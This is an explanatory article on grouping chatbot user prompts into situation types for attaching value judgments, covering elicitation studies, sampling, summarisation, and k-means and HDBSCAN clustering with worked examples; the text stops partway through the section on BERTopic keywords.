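# Clustering user prompts into situation types with embeddings and language models

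## Why value judgments are attached to kinds of prompts

A prompt is the text that a user sends to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Prompt clustering sorts a large collection of prompts into groups of similar prompts. Analysts do this with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers, with algorithms that find groups in those numbers, and increasingly with language models, which also write the assistant's answers. Companies and researchers mostly cluster prompts to learn what people use chatbots for. A smaller body of work uses the groups to decide how an assistant should behave. Groups used this way must meet a stricter standard, because whatever people decide about one prompt will determine how the assistant answers all the others in its group.

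A value judgment is a judgment about what an assistant should attend to or do when answering a prompt. A situation type is a group of prompts that developers treat as the same kind of case when deciding how the assistant should respond. Developers need situation types because people can make only a limited number of value judgments.

### How far human judgment reaches

By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day (Harvard Gazette, 2025). OpenAI has since passed one billion active users, CTV News reported, so the volume is probably higher now.

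*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger efforts to collect value judgments, which the same company ran. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, then rated six criteria for an answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, with an average of 16.7 participants per prompt. That is one judged prompt for every 2.6 million messages sent in a single day. This ratio exaggerates the gap, since most messages raise no question of values and many repeat one another, but even if only one message in a thousand raised such a question, there would still be 2.6 million of them to answer each day.

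Recruiting more people has limited benefit, because someone still has to choose what to ask them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask a person to make, and that picking the few worth asking about requires a prior theory of what values are. Their example is integrity. A choice between telling the truth and being kind is a good test of whether someone holds integrity as a value, but only a researcher who already has a concept of integrity knows that this choice tests it. Similarly, picking ten prompts to represent ten thousand requires a prior view of which differences between prompts matter.

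Principles general enough to cover everything would let developers avoid the selection problem, but Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that such principles give too little guidance. One statement that won broad support in a public exercise was "The AI should always do the right thing", which leaves open what the right thing is for any given user. In their view, values belong to contexts. People who become parents or doctors acquire values specific to those roles, such as respect for informed consent, and averaging across contexts loses that knowledge. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same project by the Meaning Alignment Institute, compares this to law, where courts rely on precedent as well as on a constitution.

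Klingefjord and colleagues raise a fair reply to this themselves, which is that a capable model might fill in the detail from its own sense of what suits the context. They grant that this could work, but object that nobody could then see which values the model was using, or check that those values were better than the average of its training data. Better models do not answer this objection, because it is about inspection rather than competence.

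Inferring general rules from single judgments is also uncertain. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an attempt to revise the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, using participants' rankings and written reasons. A researcher proposed changes by hand, and a reasoning model proposed others automatically. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether judgments on single conversations support a wider rule "is not an exact science", and that certainty would require going back to ask people about the rule itself.

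A situation type is broader than a single prompt and narrower than a universal rule. How well it works depends partly on how people phrase their judgments. In *CoVal*, each criterion belongs to one prompt. For a question about universal basic income, the criterion that a response should give evidence from real pilot schemes is useless for any prompt on another subject. Another criterion, that the response should give thorough pros and cons so that users can reach their own conclusion, would suit many policy questions.

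### Moral Graph Elicitation

Moral Graph Elicitation, the method that Klingefjord and colleagues propose, builds contexts into its data structure. Its output is a moral graph, which they define as a collection of five things, G = (S, C, U, V, E):

- **Scenarios (S)** are situations in which it is unclear how a language model should behave. In the trial each scenario was one question from a user.
- **Moral contexts (C)** are short phrases naming a morally relevant aspect of a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model writes them from the scenarios.
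- **Users (U)** are the participants.
- **Values (V)** are what participants articulate for a particular scenario, with duplicates merged.
- **Edges (E)** are directed links between two values. An edge from value *a* to value *b*, labelled with context *c*, records the view that *b* is wiser than *a* in *c*.

Each value is written as a values card, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. The list includes only criteria that reflect something the person cherishes. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and one that allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion belongs on a card. Under the card called "Igniting Curiosity", the assistant should spark genuine curiosity in the user, and the list includes signs of that curiosity and opportunities to guide users toward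 their passions. Cards are much more specific than single words such as "honesty", which corresponds to at least three different cards: one about matching claims to evidence, one about how the other person might misread one's words, and one about staying true to oneself.

A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 first asks a participant what an assistant should consider in answering the scenario. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks for a personal story or a role model, and what that person paid attention to. It then drafts a card, which the participant can correct. Participants next read three short generated stories, each about someone who used to act on one value, *a*, and now acts on another, *b*, and say whether that person became wiser. Becoming wiser means that someone who has learned to choose by *b* no longer needs *a* in that context, because *b* clarifies what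 was important about *a* or balances it against something else. If a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the graph gains an edge from *a* to *b*. To find the leading values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues run PageRank, an algorithm first built to rank web pages, so that support for a value also counts toward any value that participants considered wiser.

They tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three prompts. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent whose ten-year-old will not do homework asks how to make him behave. The third reads "Can you describe what weapons the Jan 6th rioters used?" The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 edges. On the parenting prompt, for instance, participants agreed that igniting curiosity was wiser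 than instilling discipline when the issue was motivation. The median participant took 15 minutes, 97% arrived at a values card, and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair place.

These are good figures for a process that asks strangers to reason about abortion, but participants assessed the process and the graph, and none of them had used a model trained on that graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the vote, and GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

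The method can be written as a function, MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E), which takes scenarios and people and returns contexts, values and edges. It has no step for choosing the scenarios. The trial didn't need one because it used only three prompts, which the researchers picked because they were divisive, and anyone can see that a question about abortion and a question about homework are different cases. Simply adding prompts isn't practical because the interviews take too many people and too much time. The trial used about 167 participants per prompt, so a thousand scenarios at the same rate would take some 167,000 people and, at 15 minutes each, about 42,000 hours. Covering a large collection of prompts therefore requires finding out which situations occur in it and choosing a scenario to represent each.

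Researchers already group prompts by kind to describe how people use chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from four countries, used automated topic discovery and found 50 topics for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan, which together covered 91 to 95% of the conversations in each country. A panel of participants could work through a few dozen groups, though these may not be the right groups for attaching value judgments.

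Moral contexts differ somewhat from groups of prompts. One scenario can have several contexts, the same context phrase can fit scenarios on unrelated subjects, and the context may change mid-conversation if a user who began by asking for advice starts to panic. Klingefjord and colleagues handle this with a prototype that writes a context phrase for the conversation at each turn and matches it to the phrases on the edges of their moral graph. Sorting each prompt into one group is cruder, but it shows a developer how many kinds of case there are and how common each is.

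### Embeddings, clusters and two kinds of similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts a model treats as similar lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v* with *n* numbers each, it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out the magnitude of each list, so only direction counts. The result runs from −1 to 1. With two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity.

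A partition divides a set of prompts into groups, with each prompt in one group. When an algorithm produces the partition, typically by grouping prompts whose embeddings are close, each group is called a cluster.

Two prompts are topically similar to the degree that they are about the same subject, and normatively similar to the degree that they call for the same value judgment. Prompts in a situation type need to be normatively similar. The formula above does not ensure this, because cosine similarity measures whatever likeness the embedding model has learned to represent.

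Moral Graph Elicitation uses embeddings with some caution. When a participant finishes a new card, the software uses embeddings to find similar existing cards, and a language model then decides whether any of them expresses the same value. The model applies criteria written for this purpose, such as whether two people, each following one of the cards, would pay attention to exactly the same things. The software relies on embedding distance alone to pick the stories most relevant to a participant's concerns, where a poor match does little harm.

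### Eight invented prompts

The following prompts are invented. The two right-hand columns show two ways to group them, by topic and by the decision the user faces.

| | Prompt | Topic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | My father won't take his blood pressure pills. Can I crush them into his food? | Medicine | Overriding someone's wishes |
| P2 | My sister is spending her savings on a psychic. Should I get the bank to block her card? | Money | Overriding someone's wishes |
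| P3 | I stopped taking my antidepressants. Do I have to tell my wife? | Medicine | Disclosing a secret |
| P4 | I have a large debt. Must I tell my fiancé before the wedding? | Money | Disclosing a secret |
| P5 | What is the usual dose of lisinopril? | Medicine | No decision |
| P6 | How does compound interest work? | Money | No decision |
| P7 | My father has dementia and his doctor told us to crush his pills into his food. How do I do it? | Medicine | No decision |
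| P8 | Mi padre no quiere tomarse las pastillas de la tensión. ¿Puedo triturárselas en la comida? (P1 in Spanish) | Medicine | Overriding someone's wishes |

The partition by topic has two groups, medicine (P1, P3, P5, P7, P8) and money (P2, P4, P6). The partition by decision has three: overriding someone's wishes (P1, P2, P8), disclosing a secret (P3, P4) and no decision (P5, P6, P7).

P1 and P7 describe different situations, though they share most of their vocabulary and a person sorting by subject would group them together. In P1, a man is refusing treatment and his child proposes to get around his refusal in secret. In P7, the family and the doctor have already decided what to do, and the user needs to know how to do it safely. P1 and P2 share almost no words, but in both a relative wants to stop an adult from making what looks like a bad choice.

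The partition by decision is a hypothesis about which prompts are normatively similar, and parts of it are disputable. Some people would judge P1 more severely than P2, because crushing pills into food is a deception and a call to the bank need not be. P3 carries a medical risk that P4 lacks, since stopping antidepressants abruptly can be harmful. An assistant that treated P3 purely as a question about honesty in marriage would miss this risk. Someone who thinks hidden medication always needs justifying would move P7 out of the last group.

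### Merging and splitting

Sorting prompts into groups can produce two kinds of error. A merging error puts two prompts that call for different value judgments in the same group. A splitting error puts two prompts that call for the same value judgment in different groups. Giving every prompt its own group eliminates merging errors but separates all the prompts that call for the same judgment, while putting every prompt in a single group does the reverse.

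The eight prompts make 28 pairs. If the partition by decision is right, 7 of those pairs belong together. The partition by topic keeps only 2 of the 7 together (P1 with P8, and P5 with P7), and it merges 11 pairs that should be separate. Broader categories wrongly merge even more. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. No single value judgment could cover everything that counts as practical guidance.

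The harm from a merging error depends on which prompt the participants happened to see. If P1 and P7 are in one group and participants discuss only P1, they may well conclude that the assistant should ask why the father refuses and treat the refusal as his decision. The assistant will then lecture the user in P7 about autonomy, even though that user is a carer following a doctor's instructions. If participants discuss only P7, they will probably ask for clear practical help, and the assistant will then explain to the user in P1 how to medicate a man without his knowledge.

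Splitting P1 and P2 wastes effort if they call for the same judgment, because two panels then reach it separately, each with fewer members than a single panel would have had. *CoVal* has 986 prompts with an average of 16.7 participants each, or about 16,500 reviews. That many reviews would give 165 per type if there were 100 situation types, and 16 or 17 per type if there were 1,000. When opinion is evenly divided, the standard error of a measured percentage is √(0.25/*n*) for *n* independent participants, which is about 4 percentage points with 165 people and 12 points with 16 or 17. With only 16 or 17 people per panel, two groups of prompts that need the same judgment can easily get different ones by chance, and the assistant will then treat like cases differently though nobody intended it to.

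Splitting errors are easier to repair than merging errors. A developer who notices that two groups have produced nearly the same values can join them and pool the judgments. If participants saw only one prompt from a group, the data won't reveal a merging error, because they contain no judgments on the prompts that needed a different answer. To find the error, someone has to collect judgments on several prompts from the group and compare them.

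## Choosing the conversations and the text to embed

Each of the eight invented prompts is a single message that makes sense alone, but real prompts come in conversations that can run to dozens of messages and drift between subjects. Before clustering, someone has to decide what counts as one item, which items to collect and what text will represent each one. Clustering cannot recover a situation lost at this stage.

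### Message, conversation or user

The message is the smallest unit in common use. *ShareChat* (2025), which collected chats that users had made public, used a language model to sort each user message into one of 24 topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) also labels messages, but it gives the model the earlier messages as context and has it label only the last one. Messages suit value judgments because the assistant has to decide how to respond each time the user writes. They are also the most expensive unit to label. The four-country study *How People Use ChatGPT* limited its costs by assigning topics to whole conversations, and showed the model only the first five exchanges of each.

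Treating a conversation as one item assumes that it is about one thing. Suppose a user asks for the usual dose of lisinopril (P5) and, six exchanges later, asks whether to crush the pills into a father's food (P1). A model that reads only the first five exchanges will label this a dosage question. Mixed conversations are common at work, too. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for work activities in 105,000 conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and found that users were trying to do an average of 1.68 activities per conversation. They gave each of a conversation's *k* activities a weight of 1/*k*, so that every conversation counted once. This works for measuring how common an activity is, but a partition allows only one group per item, so a developer must either pick the main request or split the conversation.

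Some researchers also use a user's full conversation history as context. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model read all of a user's conversations and wrote a short profile, which then guided the labelling of each conversation. A question about compound interest (P6) is probably homework if the same person keeps asking for help with school exercises. Groups that depend on such a profile are useful only if the assistant has the same history when it answers.

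### How sampling changes what looks common

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to sample these conversations. In one, they pick conversations at random, so long and short ones count equally. In the other, they pick the model's outputs at random, keep only the latest from each conversation, and give Clio the transcript up to that output.

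The second method, sampling outputs, favours long conversations. If each output has a chance *p* of selection, a conversation with *n* outputs enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations resemble P1 and have ten replies each, while the other 90 resemble P5 and have one reply each. Sampling conversations puts the P1 situation at 10%. Sampling outputs sparsely puts it at about 53%, because those ten conversations contain 100 of the 190 replies. Both figures are correct, but 10% is closer to the share of occasions on which someone brings the problem to the assistant, and 53% is closer to the share of the assistant's replies that a value judgment would govern. Tamkin and colleagues sampled outputs when they compared languages and conversations when they measured general usage, so percentages from the two analyses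 have different bases.

Neither method corrects for people who use a chatbot heavily. In the four-country study, participants had a mean of 162 conversations each but a median of 60, and the middle half had between 15 and 193. A random sample of conversations would include about 13 from a participant with 193 for every one from a participant with 15. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, avoided this imbalance by sampling about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more. The most active users brought more professional and creative tasks from the start. The differences between activity levels were about ten times larger than the changes in individual users over time, so heavy users' prompts are a poor guide to what occasional users will ask later.

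Analysts sometimes deliberately oversample less common groups. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, used 309,815 conversations drawn equally from three models and 20 languages, or roughly 5,000 for each combination. This provides enough conversations to study the less common languages, but group sizes no longer reflect real traffic unless analysts reweight them. Oversampling would also help with rare but serious situations. A situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations would appear only about ten times in a random sample of a million, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

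### Screening for value judgments

Analysts may want to start by removing conversations that don't involve values. Clio has an optional screening step in which a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads a conversation and answers a fixed question with "Yes" or "No". Before the 2024 US election, for instance, Tamkin and colleagues used this step to keep only conversations related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely".

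Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, came closer to screening for value judgments. They studied the values that Claude expresses, and wanted only conversations in which the assistant had to make subjective judgments. Their prompt defines four levels:

- **Level 1** questions have a definitive answer, such as the capital of France.
- **Level 2** questions rest on established knowledge but leave some choice in how to explain it, such as the symptoms of diabetes.
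- **Level 3** requests depend on personal circumstances, such as a two-week itinerary for Italy.
- **Level 4** questions turn entirely on preferences or values, such as whether to become a vegetarian.

Keeping only levels 3 and 4 left 308,210 of 700,000 conversations, or 44%. Annotators checked 90 conversations and found that the model had correctly placed 97.8% of them inside or outside those two levels.

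Subjective conversations don't always involve values, as Huang and colleagues point out. Level 3 includes questions about how to scale a database. Keeping these extra conversations wastes some effort, but wrongly rejecting relevant ones does more damage. The prompt asks whether a response can be checked against definitive standards. Some tablets are safe to crush and others are not, so a model could reasonably treat P1 as a factual question and discard it. It is even more likely to discard P7. If it discards only P7, participants won't judge that prompt, but the assistant will still have to answer the carer in it. It is safer to keep borderline cases and to read a sample of the rejects. Huang and colleagues' screen rejected 391,790 conversations, so an error rate of 2% among them would mean about 7,800 wrongly discarded.

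Exclusions made for other purposes can also remove the cases that matter here. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dropped conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. This made sense for a study of failures in ordinary use, but it removed explicit requests, and people disagree a good deal about how an assistant should handle those. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) removed users with fewer than ten interactions and conversations longer than 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Either filter could have removed a long conversation with a distressed new user.

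### Summarising before embedding

The simplest text to embed is whatever the user typed. Any pasted documents, code and assistant replies also affect an embedding of the full transcript. In Zhang and colleagues' data, raw conversations averaged 1,143 tokens, while summaries written by a model averaged 21.5. *Urania* (2025) builds a simplified version of Clio and gives the main reason for embedding summaries, which is that conversations with similar content but different structure end up closer together.

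Clio makes its summaries as follows:

1. Software converts the transcript to a standard format and inserts it into a prompt for Claude 3 Haiku.
2. The prompt asks a fixed question. For the facet that records the user's request, it is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"
3. The instructions call for an answer in English, in at most two sentences, with no proper nouns and no identifying details such as names or locations. They also tell the model to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about harmful subjects.
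4. The software starts the answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model completes it.
5. The software embeds the finished summary for clustering.

The restrictions are partly for privacy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of summaries. Writing everything in English also brings P1 and its Spanish version, P8, closer together. But a ban on locations can remove a country the user named, even when it determines whether something is legal.

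The fixed question has the largest effect because it determines what the summary keeps, and therefore which conversations end up close together. Asking for the overall request tends to produce a summary of the task. "Get advice on mixing a parent's medication into food" would accurately describe both P1 and P7, but it omits the father's refusal in one and the doctor's instruction in the other. An analyst could instead ask what choice the user faces.

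Tamkin and colleagues had people check 200 summaries, half from random conversations and half from conversations that safety software had flagged. The reviewers judged 96% accurate. The main failure was in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This is a serious bias for value judgments, because a user who spends an hour on a cover letter and then mentions having stopped antidepressants without telling a spouse (P3) may appear in the data only as someone who wanted a cover letter. The check was also less demanding than a situation type requires. Reviewers had to say whether a summary reflected the exchange, and the summary of the medication conversation above would probably pass.

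Some evidence suggests that summaries work better than raw text, but it comes from question answering, not clustering. Zhang and colleagues tested models on questions about patterns across thousands of conversations, such as which topics were popular in a given place. With standard retrieval, which uses embeddings to find relevant conversations, summaries raised scores by 4.5 to 14.4 points out of 100. However, the researchers had derived the topics in the correct answers from model-written summaries, which probably gave summaries an advantage.

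### What extraction costs

In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio would cost $48.81. Extraction accounted for $45.00, naming the clusters for $3.75 and building a hierarchy for $0.06. For extraction, they assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation, 300 tokens of instructions and a 100-token summary. Claude 3 Haiku then cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, so the $45.00 consisted of $32.50 for input and $12.50 for output.

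At other prices, extraction for *N* conversations costs *N*(1,300*r* + 100*w*), where *r* and *w* are the prices of reading and writing one token. Summaries as short as those of Zhang and colleagues would have cut the writing cost from $12.50 to about $2.70. Screening first saves almost nothing at this stage, because at the 2024 prices, reading 100,000 conversations to answer a yes/no question costs at least $25, and extracting summaries from the 44% that pass costs another $19.80. A second open question, asked separately, adds about $45. A million conversations would cost $450 per question, much less than the cost of interviewing participants.

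### One prompt with others as context

Counts and colleagues chose one user prompt at random from each Copilot conversation, and a model classified what the user wanted, with three other prompts from the same conversation as context. Their main sample had 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. Unlike always taking the first prompt, random selection can include later requests, even those that a summary of the whole conversation might drop.

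The context is included to handle prompts like "give me 10 more", which is their example. Embedded alone, this prompt would land near other requests for more of something, regardless of what the user wanted more of. The user might want ten more recipes or ten more insults to send to a classmate, and no single value judgment covers both. The three extra prompts will often make the request clear, but in a long conversation they may not include the prompt needed to understand it. About 8% of the prompts still ended up as ambiguous or other.

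For value judgments, an analyst could combine this method with Clio's by having a model summarise what the user wants at one chosen point, given the conversation so far. Each item would then correspond to one reply the assistant has to make. Each item would cost about as much as in Clio, but covering every message would multiply the total.

### What public collections over-represent

Few people outside AI companies can sample a company's own traffic, so most researchers rely on public collections. The best known is WildChat. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered it by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. They made the offer on Hugging Face, a site mainly for people who work with AI. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says WildChat is probably the best public dataset, but notes that its users are anonymous and nobody has a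 clear picture of who they are.

WildChat's users seem to be unusually committed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat most closely resembles the most active users of Bing Copilot. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Bing Copilot, while travel made up 0.6% in WildChat and 3.2% in Bing Copilot. Later parts of WildChat also contain huge numbers of near-identical prompts that appear to come from automated programs. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

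LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Tamkin and colleagues found many attempts in it to test the models' limits, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Situation types built from this collection would cover provocation in detail, but a user who writes something shocking to see what happens may need a different answer from one who means it. Collections of publicly shared chats are likely to miss conversations like P3, which few people would publish.

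Reweighting a public collection until its topics match those of real traffic may not be enough to make it representative. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. For pairs of collections, selecting subsets with the same mix of tasks, topics, follow-up patterns and lengths lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, against 50% by chance. Some of the remaining difference may be in style, which wouldn't change what the assistant should do. But two collections with equal shares of medical questions can still differ in how many come from people like the user in P1 and how many from people like the user in P7, and matching by topic would not correct that.

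## Grouping texts by their embeddings

Once each conversation's text has an embedding, an algorithm can group the embeddings. K-means and BERTopic are two common ways to do this. K-means assigns every prompt to one of a fixed number of clusters. BERTopic is a pipeline that finds dense regions among the embeddings, and it can leave a large share of the prompts unclustered. The two differ most in how they treat unusual prompts, some of which can lead to serious harm if answered poorly.

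### K-means

K-means describes each cluster by its centre, the average of the embeddings in it. For *k* clusters *C*₁ to *C*ₖ with centres *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ, the aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances from the embeddings to their centres:

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

For embeddings *u* and *v* of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*), so prompts with higher cosine similarity are closer together.

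The analyst chooses *k*, and the software picks *k* starting centres, often at random. It then alternates between an assignment step, which puts each embedding in the cluster with the nearest centre, and an update step, which moves each centre to the average of its cluster. Neither step can increase *J*, so prompts eventually stop changing cluster and the algorithm ends.

This example represents the embeddings of the eight prompts as points in two dimensions, with invented coordinates. The first coordinate runs from medicine to money, and the second increases with how much the prompt says about another person's affairs. The dimensions of real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. The example uses *k* = 2 and starts with the centres on P1 and P2.

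| Prompt | Point | Squared distance to P1 | Squared distance to P2 | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (father refuses pills) | (1, 5) | 0 | 36 | A |
| P2 (sister's savings) | (7, 5) | 36 | 0 | B |
| P3 (antidepressants, wife) | (3, 3) | 8 | 20 | A |
| P4 (debt, fiancé) | (6, 3) | 29 | 5 | B |
| P5 (lisinopril dose) | (2, 1) | 17 | 41 | A |
| P6 (compound interest) | (8, 1) | 65 | 17 | B |
| P7 (father with dementia) | (2, 5) | 1 | 25 | A |
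| P8 (P1 in Spanish) | (1, 6) | 1 | 37 | A |

The update step moves the centre of A to (1.8, 4) and the centre of B to (7, 3), which lowers *J* from 49 to 28.8. A second assignment step changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with the partition by topic.

K-means can produce a worse grouping if it starts from different centres. When the first centres are at P1 and P3, the algorithm ends with P1, P7 and P8 in one cluster and the other five prompts in the other, and *J* is 39.3. Analysts therefore usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest *J*.

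### Choosing the number of clusters

Minimising *J* cannot determine *k*, because the lowest achievable *J* keeps falling as clusters are added and reaches zero when every prompt has its own cluster. For the eight points, it is 81.4 with one cluster, 28.8 with two, 13.8 with three, 6.3 with four and 3.8 with five. One common method is to plot these values and look for the bend after which adding clusters reduces *J* much less, but here a person could reasonably choose two, three or four clusters. McInnes and Healy (2017) say in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* that such methods are often subjective.

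Tamkin and colleagues set the number of clusters in Clio, *k*, according to the size of the dataset, and it can reach many thousands. Their cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, or 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations. Even when people can judge far fewer groups than that, starting with many clusters and merging similar ones is safer, because wrongly split groups are easier to fix than wrongly merged ones.

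A larger *k* doesn't necessarily separate the right prompts, though. With six clusters, *J* is lowest for the eight points when P2, P3, P4, P5 and P6 each have their own cluster and P1, P7 and P8 share one. The extra clusters separate points that are far apart, but in this layout the prompts about the father who refuses his pills and the father with dementia are close together.

### Borders without gaps

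Tamkin and colleagues mainly use k-means for Clio, having tried other clustering methods. They found that it works surprisingly well on what they describe as "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", where one type blends into the next without a clear gap. K-means doesn't need gaps because it divides any collection into groups of nearby points.

This is a good reason to use k-means to describe what people ask about, and also a reason not to treat the borders between its clusters as moral ones. The border between two clusters lies where the distances to their centres are equal, and the centres depend on which prompts are in the sample. Suppose the two finished clusters receive a ninth prompt, from someone whose mother is spending her savings on an unproven cancer cure, at (4.5, 5). Its squared distance is 8.3 to the medicine centre and 10.3 to the money centre, so it joins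 medicine. If the sample had contained ten more dosage questions at the same point as P5, the medicine centre would have been at (1.9, 2), with a squared distance of 15.6, and the prompt would have joined money even though the mother's situation was the same.

Many cases also fall between P1 and P7. A father may refuse his pills on some days and forget them on others, or he may have early dementia and nobody has consulted his doctor. People might agree that the right answer changes somewhere along this range, but nothing in k-means makes the border fall there. Two prompts on either side of a border can be more alike than two at opposite ends of the same cluster. When a prompt is almost as close to a second centre as to its own, a developer should check the judgments for both clusters before applying either.

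### The BERTopic pipeline

BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022) is a topic model, a method for finding recurring themes in a collection of documents. It combines existing tools for embedding, dimension reduction and clustering with a new way of extracting keywords.

The pipeline works with any embedding model trained to reflect similarity of meaning. Grootendorst compared four models by topic coherence, a score for how strongly a topic's top words are associated with one another. On two news collections, all four scored between 0.149 and 0.173. On Donald Trump's tweets, three scored between 0.051 and 0.066, while the fourth, Doc2Vec, scored −0.088. Many prompts are as short as tweets, so a model that works well on articles still needs testing on prompts.

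**Dimension reduction.** With hundreds of dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour can be almost as far away as its furthest. This makes crowded regions hard to find. BERTopic therefore shortens each embedding to a few numbers with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). As *UMAP* (2018) explains, the software first finds the *n* nearest neighbours of each point and gives each link a weight:

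$$w_{ij}=e^{-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i}$$

Here *dᵢⱼ* is the distance from point *i* to its neighbour *j*, and *ρᵢ* is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour (not counting exact duplicates, which get a weight of 1). The software sets *σᵢ* so that the *n* weights add to log₂ *n*. If the links between two points have weights *a* and *b* in the two directions, the combined weight is *a* + *b* − *ab*. The software then lays the points out in fewer dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing points away from a random sample of others. The random sampling is one reason two runs can differ.

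The weights are relative to each point's surroundings. A prompt whose three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets the same weights as one whose neighbours lie at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Even a prompt unlike anything else in the collection has one link at full weight, so some of the evidence of its isolation is lost before clustering begins.

UMAP doesn't always improve the clusters either. *A Manifold-Aware Topic Modeling Approach via Rank-Based Prototypes* (2026) reports tests of a different topic model with and without it. In one version of the model, adding UMAP raised purity (the share of documents that belong to the majority category in their cluster) by 1.7 and 6.1 percentage points on two collections and lowered it by 0.2 points on a third.

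**Clustering.** HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. McInnes and Healy define it with two distances. The core distance *κ*(*a*) is the distance from point *a* to its *s*-th nearest neighbour, where the analyst chooses *s*. It is small in a crowd and large on the outskirts. The mutual reachability distance between two different points is the largest of three numbers:

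$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b)=\max\{\kappa(a),\;\kappa(b),\;d(a,b)\}$$

Among the eight invented points, P3 and P5 are 2.2 apart. With *s* = 2, their mutual reachability distance is 4, because P5's second-nearest neighbour is 4 away. P1 and P7 are in a denser area, so the distance between them rises only from 1 to 1.4. The larger increase in sparse areas makes it harder for a stray point to link two clusters.

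HDBSCAN connects points whose mutual reachability distance is within a threshold, then tracks how the groups break up as the threshold falls. P1, P7 and P8 are still connected at a threshold of 2, while the other five prompts stand alone. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size. When a group breaks up, pieces smaller than this drop out as stray points, and new clusters form only if at least two pieces are large enough.

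HDBSCAN chooses between a large cluster and the smaller ones inside it by comparing their stability. It calculates stability using *λ*, which is one divided by the threshold and so rises with density. For each point in a cluster, it subtracts the value of *λ* at which the cluster appeared from the value at which the point leaves. The cluster's stability is the sum of these differences.

Suppose a cluster of 50 prompts appears at *λ* = 2 and splits at *λ* = 4 into two clusters of 20, while the other ten prompts drop out. The large cluster has a stability of 50 × 2 = 100. If the small clusters last until *λ* = 5, each has a stability of 20, so HDBSCAN keeps the large cluster with all 50 prompts. If they last until *λ* = 10, each has a stability of 120, so HDBSCAN keeps the two small clusters and labels the other ten prompts as noise. Noise prompts, also called outliers, belong to no cluster,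 so the result is not strictly a partition.

**Keywords.** BERTopic then joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and scores each term *t* in cluster *c* by class-based TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

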